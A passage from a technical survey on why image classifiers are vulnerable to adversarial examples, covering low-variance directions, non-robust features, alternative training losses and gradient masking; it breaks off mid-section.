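Images vary a lot along some directions in pixel space but hardly at all along most. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measures this using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data varies along them. The first 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components account for 95% of the variation, as do the first 153 of MNIST's 784. An attacker can change an image along the remaining directions as freely as along any others.

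A network can be fragile in these directions for two reasons. In a flat direction, the data doesn't vary at all, so training leaves the starting weights there unchanged, and the resulting sensitivity does nothing for accuracy. In a faint direction, the data varies slightly in a way that predicts the label, so a standard loss rewards the network for responding to it, and this sensitivity may be part of what makes the network accurate.

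### Weights that training never changes

Take a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, in which neuron j has input weights wⱼ and output weight uⱼ. Each step of gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the input weights by

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n)·uⱼ·(the sum of pᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training points at which neuron j is active)

where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ)), as before. The change is a weighted sum of training points. If all the training points lie in a subspace P that passes through the origin, every such sum lies in P too. Now split wⱼ into a part inside P and a part rⱼ perpendicular to P. No number of steps will change rⱼ. Another standard loss would only replace the factors pᵢ, so the result is the same.

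The values of rⱼ have no effect on training either, because rⱼ·x is zero for every x in P. They matter only when an attacker moves an input out of P. A perturbation δ perpendicular to P changes the input to neuron j by rⱼ·δ.

Melamed and colleagues worked out the consequences for a network with m neurons and d inputs. The input weights start with the usual variance of 1/d, and the output weights stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. If P has d − ℓ dimensions and k neurons are active at some point in P, the slope of the score perpendicular to P at that point is very likely at least √(kℓ/(2md)), and is typically about √(kℓ/(md)).

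If half of the neurons are active and P leaves out 90% of the dimensions, the typical slope is 0.67, so a score of 5 falls to zero after a distance of about 7.5. This is small compared with the length of the input, which is 100 for 10,000 coordinates of size 1. The slope depends only on k/m and ℓ/d, so if these fractions stay fixed, the distance stays the same as d grows, while the length of the input grows like √d.

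The slope only estimates the distance, so Melamed and colleagues also proved a second theorem. It gives a single direction perpendicular to P along which a perturbation can flip the label of any given point in P with high probability. Only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the point. The theorem allows any number and arrangement of training points within P, and it doesn't require training to approach a KKT point. But it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which for d = 10,000 allows no more than 21 neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of the proof technique. The theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have output weights that oppose the label, the bound is about 48 times the score, whereas the slope suggests a length of 1.5 times the score.

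### Smaller starting weights and an l2 penalty

The perpendicular slope is proportional to the size of the starting weights. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the slope is very likely to be at most 1/√d. The estimated distance to the boundary in these directions then grows like √d, as does the length of the input.

An l2 penalty on the weights has a similar effect. Adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss multiplies every rⱼ by 1 − ηλ at each step, and no gradient from the data offsets this shrinkage. With a step size η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, rⱼ halves about every 14,000 steps, and 0.7% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

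Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks trained on either random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions or MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. They attacked 200 points from each dataset in three ways: within the data subspace, perpendicular to it and without restriction. When the first layer's starting weights were smaller, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but attacks within the subspace needed almost the same perturbation as before. Small starting weights therefore reduce only the fragility that comes from directions in which the data hardly varies.

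The projection removed all variation from 752 of the 784 MNIST directions. In the original images, many of those directions have some variation. Weights along such a direction receive small updates, so they may stay near their starting values for a long time, but the theorems do not cover this case. They also do not cover data on a curved surface, which Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem. If the subspace is offset from the origin, the weights perpendicular to it do change, and a larger offset changes them more, as in Nar and colleagues' linear example.

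### Boundary tilting

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had already described the geometry for linear classifiers. Tilting the weight vector towards a direction in which the data does not vary brings the boundary closer to every point without changing any predicted label, as in the earlier example where the third coordinate is always zero.

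A classifier's boundary can tilt toward a direction in which the data hardly varies while changing very few labels. In one example, the data has variance 1 in the classifier's original direction and 10⁻⁶ in the new one. Increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of points, but it reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

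To find out why training would choose such a boundary, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with different penalties on the size of the weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was 5% of a right angle with the strongest penalty and 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest with an intermediate penalty. With a weak penalty, the classifier used low-variance directions to fit the last few training images, and its adversarial perturbations looked like noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that strong adversarial examples come from overfitting and suggested that the same is true of deep networks.

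However, their support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the data did not vary at all. Such a tilt would make the weights larger without improving the fit, so even a weak penalty on their size rules it out. Gradient descent from random weights has no such penalty, and Melamed and colleagues showed how it can leave a classifier tilted in this way.

Where the penalty applies also matters. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images so that every principal component had the same variance, then trained a well-tuned support vector machine on them. Its test error was only 1.5%, but perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels because the rescaling had amplified rounding errors in components that should have been constant. A penalty on the weights therefore controls the boundary in pixel space only if the classifier works on pixels, and the later layers of a network do not.

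Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. Experiments described below found that adversarial perturbations can contain information that helps a network classify new images, which is a stronger objection to the overfitting account.

### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a nonlinear version. In their simulation, red and blue training points were arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. The network's boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red points and just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colours with vertical walls as one might expect.

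In their model, the sheet is the manifold of natural images, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface (clinging), then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the surface, but this steepness also lets a small step off the surface cross the boundary. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, although the distance was already small at the start.

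Shamir and colleagues also estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, and then restricted attacks to directions along the estimated manifold or perpendicular to it. The table gives the average distance each attack needed, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column gives the expected multiple along the manifold if the slope of the score pointed in a random direction, which is the square root of the ratio of image dimensions to manifold dimensions.

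| Dataset | Dimensions of the manifold and of the images | Perpendicular attack | Attack along the manifold | Expected along the manifold for a random slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 1.03 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 and 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 and 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

Most of the large difference between the two attacks follows from the number of dimensions alone, though Shamir and colleagues took it as support for their model. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks along the manifold more than expected from a random slope, but on MNIST and ImageNet it resisted them less than expected.

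The estimated manifold is also inaccurate at the scale of adversarial perturbations, because images are farther from it than from their adversarial examples. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, whereas unrestricted attacks had to move an image only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15, respectively.

The claim that networks develop a steep perpendicular slope to make training easier also needs qualifying, because training cannot change the first layer's perpendicular weights if the data lies in a flat subspace through the origin. Training can still make the slope steeper by increasing the size of the weights in later layers or changing which neurons are active. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples so often transfer between networks.

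### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of faint but predictive variation. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is y·μ plus noise with standard deviation 1, where μ = 3/√d.

With d = 10,000, μ is 0.03, so a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

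On this data, the linear classifier that minimises the average cross-entropy gives the strong feature a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 2μ = 0.06. Together, the weak features add 18 to the score margin on average, about six times the most that the strong feature can add. The classifier's accuracy is 99.95%.

An attacker who changes each weak feature by 2μ = 0.06 turns their contribution from 18 into −18, and accuracy falls to about 0.6%. This perturbation is small compared with both the noise and the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under any perturbation of less than 1 per feature.

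Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this problem. Take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, its weak features look like those of the other class, so the input is indistinguishable from an unperturbed input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. An accurate classifier has to label such inputs −1, so it gets the attacked input wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. A classifier with a clean error rate of δ can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, or 19% if its clean accuracy is 99%.

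They also proved that minimising the soft-margin loss of a support vector machine gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy when μ is at least 4/√d. Minimising the same loss on perturbed inputs instead leads to the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the set-up somewhat misleading because it suggests that non-robust features alone can give the best possible accuracy. In the numbers above, the strong feature does raise accuracy, but only from 99.87% to 99.95%. More importantly, no classifier for this data is both highly accurate and robust, so the model cannot explain why training misses a robust boundary where one exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even when such a classifier exists, a network may rely on faint features to reach its accuracy.

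### Robust and non-robust datasets

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that real image datasets contain such signals. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation. The paper's framework uses the simplest loss, minus the average score margin, which depends only on how well each feature correlates with the label. Because of the scaling, a pattern that changes each pixel by a thousandth counts as much as an equally predictive one that changes the whole image.

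"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the data causes fragility by building a training set that contains mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 image, the researchers started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the original, then gave the new image the original's label. As a control, they built a second set the same way using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, with and without l2 attacks.

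| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack at 0.25 (%) | Under attack at 0.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a moderately robust network from suitable data, so the training method alone does not determine how fragile a network is. But the robustness still came indirectly from adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network determined what the new images contained. The network trained on those images was also much less robust than the adversarially trained one, with 48.20% accuracy under the weaker attack compared with 82.48%.

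In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations carry useful information. They perturbed each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. The perturbations had an l2 norm of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at most 3 on the larger images of Restricted ImageNet. A picture of a dog relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog to a person. The researchers then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

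| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, target always the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the target is always the next class. Each training image still looks like its original class to a person but is labeled as the next one, so a network that learned only from what is visible would assign every test image to the next class. The CIFAR-10 network chose the next class for 16.2% of test images and the correct class for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 65.5% for the next class and 5.8% for the correct one.

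### Why a faint direction can get a large weight

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same variances. The most likely class for an input depends on a linear score that weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. A direction with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if its variance is small enough.

For example, suppose the means in two directions are 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05. Each direction alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, so the score is ten times as sensitive to a change in the second direction as to an equal change in the first. Using both directions raises accuracy to 99.8%, but the distance from a class mean to the boundary is only 0.2, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the first direction alone.

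They proved that training on perturbed inputs leaves the learned means unchanged but increases the learned variances, with larger proportional increases where the variance is small. In their formula, setting λ = 10 changes the two weights in the example to 2.34 and 0.85, which raises the distance to 0.97 and lowers accuracy to 98.1%. They also showed that, for a given total variance, an adversary does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

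In these examples, making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also sketch a two-dimensional dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They claim, without proof, that training with any standard loss function would still produce a non-robust classifier there. This claim needs conditions, because Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the largest l2 margin on any separable data if the classifier is linear and has no offset. A non-robust result would then require an offset, a different norm or training that stops early.

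### Adversarial examples without useful features

In one of several replies to this work in the journal *Distill*, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that small perturbations can also contain traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the images with random targets, so such traces may account for some of the 63.3%. On the images whose target was always the next class, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the original result on these images probably does depend on non-robust features.

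In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He looked for perturbations that made one ResNet18 predict the target class while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still predicted the correct one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target, using both these perturbations and standard ones.

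| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network (%) | Fools a newly trained network (%) | After training on the relabelled images: correct answers (%) | After training on the relabelled images: answers shifted to the next class (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, l-infinity | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, l2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
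| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled a newly trained network. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels and learned almost nothing else.

He also gave an example of fragility in data that has no vulnerable directions. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had used the pixel noise to memorise the wrong labels. A network trained for only one pass over the data was robust.

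In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing the bugs from networks would therefore not be enough to make them robust. They also saw Nakkiran's result as evidence for their explanation of transfer, because perturbations that did not transfer also taught new networks nothing useful.

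This answer is convincing, but it leaves open how much of a network's fragility comes from useful features. Nakkiran's table also shows that networks do not always prefer non-robust features. After standard l-infinity perturbations, the shifted answer was more common than the correct one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with smaller l2 perturbations.

Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), questioned what the relabelling experiment demonstrates. Wallace trained a network on unmodified images that all had wrong labels, and it still did well on correctly labelled test images. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues responded that such errors also pass on useful features. For instance, a weak model might label a horse on green grass as a frog, and a new network trained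 on that label could learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

Shamir and colleagues offer a purely geometric explanation. In their model, the perturbations move cats to one side of the image manifold and the other class to the opposite side. A new network's boundary first clings to the surface formed by these displaced images, then forms dimples back towards the original manifold, so it ends up close to the first network's boundary. But a boundary along the original manifold would also separate the displaced images and would be farther from them, though it would leave the labels of unperturbed images undecided. The explanation therefore depends on the clinging phase, and their evidence for that phase is limited.

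In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) pointed out a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature: the sum of a useless, non-robust feature and a useful, robust one counts as a useful non-robust feature. A classifier that combines a strong feature with a large leftover weight in a flat direction fits this description, even though the flat direction predicts nothing. Nakkiran similarly calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but say that their experiment excludes them, because a perturbation would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then associate the useful part with the wrong class.

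### Later work on the feature account

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of recognisable objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test than classification accuracy. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that they fail this test.

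*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws on the disagreement between Ilyas and Nakkiran to separate adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. On this view, a single robust accuracy figure mixes two kinds of failure. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) proves that for losses that are linear in the features, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is due entirely to non-robust features. It leaves open how to identify the non-robust features that are also useful and how to replace them without losing accuracy.

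### Telling the two cases apart

Flat and faint directions lead to different predictions for several measurements.

| Measurement | Flat direction | Faint predictive direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation of new images along the direction | None | Small |
| Correlation of that variation with the label | None | Above zero |
| Accuracy after removing the direction from all images | Unchanged | Lower, unless other features make up for it |
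| Robustness after starting from much smaller weights | Higher | Little changed |
| Effect of the perturbation on a network with other starting weights | Usually none | Often the same wrong label |
| Training on perturbed, relabelled images | Teaches nothing about clean images | Gives many correct labels on clean images |

Goh gives a formula that combines the first two rows for a linear feature. Under l2 perturbations of size ε, a feature that measures position along one principal component has a robust usefulness of ρ − ε/s, where ρ is its correlation with the label and s is the standard deviation of the data along that component. The penalty ε/s grows without limit as s goes to zero. With ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the robust usefulness is 0.15 for s = 5 and −0.3 for s = 0.5.

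When Goh plotted the components for trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, those with little variation were also less useful, and none stood out as both useful and non-robust. But he could construct a useful, non-robust feature by combining many weak components, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Examining one direction at a time may therefore miss weak components that are useful together. Prach and Lampert's experiment avoids this problem because it removed whole ranges of components.

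The transfer and relabelling results in Nakkiran's table suggest that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 networks rely at least partly on faint predictive signals. Weights left over from initialisation differ at random between networks, so they could hardly explain why 82.5% of the l2 perturbations fooled a new network. Nakkiran's own perturbations behave as expected for directions in which the data hardly varies, but memorised labelling mistakes could produce the same result.

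Using smaller starting weights would help to separate these possibilities, because it shrinks the weights that training never corrects but should not stop the network from memorising wrong labels. Melamed and colleagues ran this test on images projected onto 32 components. Running it on unprojected images would show how much of the fragility of ordinary image classifiers comes from uncorrected weights.

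## What happens when the loss is replaced

The most direct way to test how much the loss matters is to train the same network on the same data with a different loss and see whether the decision boundary moves. Several groups have done this with losses computed on unperturbed images. Most reported large gains in robustness, but much of that gain often disappeared under stronger attacks.

### A loss on pairs of examples

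In their experiment with planes and horses, Nar and colleagues compared cross-entropy with what they call differential training, in which each term of the loss compares two examples from opposite classes. For a linear classifier, the loss is the sum of

log(1 + exp(−w·(x − x′)))

over every pair of a positive point x and a negative point x′. It does not involve the offset. After training, one places the boundary halfway between the lowest positive score and the highest negative score.

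Nar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this loss approaches the largest possible l2 margin. The loss is the logistic loss for a classifier without an offset, on a dataset of the differences x − x′ between positive points x and negative points x′, all labelled +1. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, w approaches the direction of the smallest weights for which w·(x − x′) is at least 1 for every pair. A support vector machine finds the smallest weights for which some offset makes every positive score at least 1 and every negative score at most −1. Such an offset exists exactly when w·(x − x′) is at least 2 for every pair, so the two problems differ only by a factor of 2 and their solutions have the same direction.

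In the earlier example with training points at (11, 1) and (9, 1), cross-entropy produced a tilted boundary with a margin of 0.196. The pair loss uses only the difference between the two points, (2, 0), so every gradient step is along the first coordinate and the margin is 1. Subtraction cancels any coordinate that is the same for all points, which removes the cause of the poor margin in Nar and colleagues' Theorem 1.

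Pairing 5,000 planes with 5,000 horses gives 25 million pairs, but training on a few percent of them was enough to reach a test accuracy similar to that of cross-entropy. Nar and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers, a single gradient step on one pair gives a direction that separates the classes if the gap between them is at least five times the largest distance within a class.

In neural networks, the logistic pair loss did not produce a large input margin. Nar and colleagues point out that it does not limit the steepness of the earlier layers. They had more success with a squared version:

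(f(x) − f(x′) − 1)²

Their partial explanation is that gradient descent on a squared error is more likely to reach a function that is not steep.

The comparison between planes and horses therefore changed two things at once, by using pairs and by squaring. Algebra suggests that the pairing mattered less. Averaged over all pairs, the squared pair loss equals the variance of the scores in the positive class, plus their variance in the negative class, plus (gap − 1)², where the gap is the difference between the two classes' average scores. If the classes count equally and the offset is always the best one, the ordinary squared loss with targets of +½ and −½ gives the same expression with the last term halved. Nar and colleagues do not report a run with the ordinary squared loss, which would have tested this.

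Both networks were tested against two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps that raise the loss while keeping the perturbation within the permitted size. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Under both attacks, the network trained on pairs stayed much more accurate than the cross-entropy network, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Its accuracy under PGD was almost the same on test images as on training images, which is unusual. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, for example, did far worse under attack on test images than on training images.

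Nar and colleagues also trained a small network on points in a plane, where no attack is needed because one can draw the boundary. With cross-entropy, the boundary passed extremely close to the training points, while with the squared pair loss it stayed well away from them.

In the discussion they concede that the problem is not peculiar to cross-entropy, although the title of their paper blames it. If the features lie in a low-dimensional subspace, any of the usual losses on single examples leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, and gradient descent may move the weights along them. In the two-point example, gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss, starting from zero, reaches w = (1, −5) and b = −5, because these are the smallest weights and offset that give outputs of exactly 1 and −1. They produce the same tilted boundary as cross-entropy. Pairing therefore solves the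 problem in the linear example, where the squared loss does not, but pairing alone was not enough in the networks.

### Squared loss

The ordinary squared loss is a serious alternative to cross-entropy because it loses little or no accuracy. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a large comparison by Hui and Belkin in which the squared loss tended to do better on language tasks and cross-entropy was usually slightly better on images.

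The squared loss is lowest at a score margin of 1, so scaling up the scores past that point increases the loss. The input margin then depends almost entirely on how steeply the scores change with the input.

Hu and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features. If there is a gap between the classes, then with high probability the trained network makes no mistakes, and its boundary is at least some distance C from every possible input. C does not shrink as the training set grows. The proof shows that the score has magnitude at least ¼ at every possible input and limits how quickly the score can change, so an input must move some minimum distance before its score reaches zero. The theorem does not specify how large C is or show that cross-entropy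 does any worse.

They then trained standard image networks with both losses, five times each. For the squared loss, they represented the classes by equally spaced points on a sphere and penalised the squared distance between the network's output and the correct point. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks use l-infinity perturbations of 2/255, and AutoAttack is a set of four attacks.

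| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 2.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Squared | 95.04 | 30.53 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Squared | 95.02 | 37.47 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Squared | 78.91 | 13.76 | 3.67 |
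| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Squared | 79.65 | 6.48 | 2.73 |

Under PGD, the squared loss looks much more robust. On CIFAR-10 it gains 22 points with the ResNet-18 and 36 with the Wide ResNet. Under AutoAttack, these gains shrink to 1.4 and 5 points. The squared loss is still ahead in all four comparisons, so it probably moves the boundary a little. But at 4/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.16% or less.

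The squared loss also has a modest advantage in tests with random noise, which do not rely on an attack. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet scored 60.91% with the squared loss and 56.63% with cross-entropy. For the ResNet-18, the difference was half a percentage point.

The difference was easier to see in two dimensions, where Hu and colleagues trained networks on two interlocking spirals of 100 points each. The squared loss with an l2 penalty gave a smoother boundary with a larger margin than cross-entropy. However, they chose the penalty separately for each loss, and adding a penalty also improved cross-entropy, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

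### What the margin theorems leave open

The theorems that predict fragile ReLU networks do not apply to the squared loss. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the maximum-margin results are for losses with an exponential tail. With the squared loss, the weights can settle at a finite solution instead of growing forever.

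Training a linear model from zero with the squared loss finds the smallest set of weights that produces the target outputs exactly. When the data has far more dimensions than points, this solution can be the maximum l2 margin classifier, in which case replacing cross-entropy with the squared loss would not change the boundary.

Less is known about ReLU networks. Lai and colleagues proved that with one or two neurons and random high-dimensional data, gradient descent on the squared loss ends up close to the smallest weights that fit the targets. They cite a proof that gradient flow reaches exactly those weights if the training points are at right angles to one another. They also cite a proof that no such rule holds for arbitrary data, even with a single neuron.

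The case of points at right angles suggests that the squared loss can also lead to fragile networks. In Vardi and colleagues' fragility theorem, every KKT point gives all the training points a score margin of exactly 1. The smallest weights with margins of at least 1 are therefore also the smallest with margins of exactly 1, and the squared loss leads to these weights. They are a KKT point, so the network is fragile. The argument is incomplete because the squared-loss result covers networks without offsets, while the fragility theorem covers networks with them. For realistic data and networks, the theory does not determine whether the squared loss is better than cross-entropy.

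### Gradient masking

PGD and AutoAttack gave very different results for the same networks, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of where the boundary is. PGD follows the gradient of a loss, and a network can have gradients that don't lead to the boundary even when it is very close, a problem called gradient masking.

The earlier classifier g(x) = −1 + 100·max(0, x − 0.98) outputs 1 at the training point x = 1 and crosses zero at 0.99. Compare it with

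h(x) = −1 + 200·max(0, x − 0.985) − 200·max(0, x − 0.995)

which also outputs 1 at x = 1 and crosses zero at 0.99, but is flat from 0.995 onwards. An attack that starts at x = 1 and follows the slope of g quickly crosses the boundary. On h, the slope is zero, so the same attack has no direction to follow and fails. Yet the two boundaries are identical, and choosing random points within 0.02 of x = 1 would find a mistake in h about a quarter of the time.

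With the squared loss, the attack's objective can cause masking. Attacks usually work by raising the loss that the network was trained on. When the score margin s is exactly 1, the slope of (1 − s)² is zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. If it does move away from that point, it can raise the loss from 0 to 4 by lowering the margin to −1, which changes the predicted label, or by raising it to 3, which only makes the network more confident in the right answer. Hu and colleagues noticed this problem and had PGD raise the cross-entropy of the network's predicted probabilities instead. Even so, PGD missed about a third of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found on CIFAR-10.

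Very confident networks trained with cross-entropy can mask gradients as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. Ten steps of PGD failed on only 0.25% of them, and AutoAttack fooled the network on those too. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on the images where PGD failed, compared with about 3,000 where it succeeded.

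*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many proposed defences relied on gradient masking, and that AutoAttack became a standard test in response. AutoAttack combines two automatically tuned versions of PGD with a search for the nearest point on the decision boundary and an attack that uses no gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks trained without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

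Testing with very large perturbations is another way to check a defence's reported robustness. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing on balanced classes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious of a defence whose reported accuracy was almost 40% at this perturbation size. With a better attack, they reduced its accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

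Nar and colleagues used standard software for their two attacks and do not describe an attack designed for the pair loss. Their network may well have been more robust than the cross-entropy network, as it was on two-dimensional data, but the size of the gain on images is uncertain.

### Large-margin loss

Instead of hoping that a loss will happen to produce a large input margin, one can put an estimate of the input margin into the loss. Elsayed and colleagues used the estimate described earlier, the difference between two classes' scores divided by the size of the difference between their gradients. If this estimated distance is r, negative for a misclassified point, the penalty is

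max(0, γ − r)

where γ is the distance they want. They add up the penalties over the wrong classes or take the largest, and add a little cross-entropy to speed up training. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, and the method coincides with a support vector machine. For a network, they can apply the penalty to the input, to hidden layers or to both.

The new loss improved accuracy under both attacks tested, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On ImageNet, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 33% to 44% at a perturbation size of 0.1, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 78%. On MNIST, when the adversarial examples came from a separate network trained with cross-entropy, accuracy at the same perturbation size rose from 67% to 90%.

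The estimate is wrong for the classifier h at x = 1. The slope there is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite and the penalty is zero, although the boundary is only 0.01 away. The loss can therefore reward the flatness that makes attacks fail.

A second weakness in the training is that Elsayed and colleagues treat the size of the gradients as a constant when they update the weights, to save computation. Each update therefore increases the difference in scores but ignores how the change in the weights affects the size of the gradients. They found that this simplification made little difference to accuracy on MNIST.

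Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested the loss with AutoAttack on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and compared it with a more elaborate method called DyART. DyART searches for the boundary point nearest to each correctly classified training image and calculates how changing the weights would move the boundary there. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with l-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

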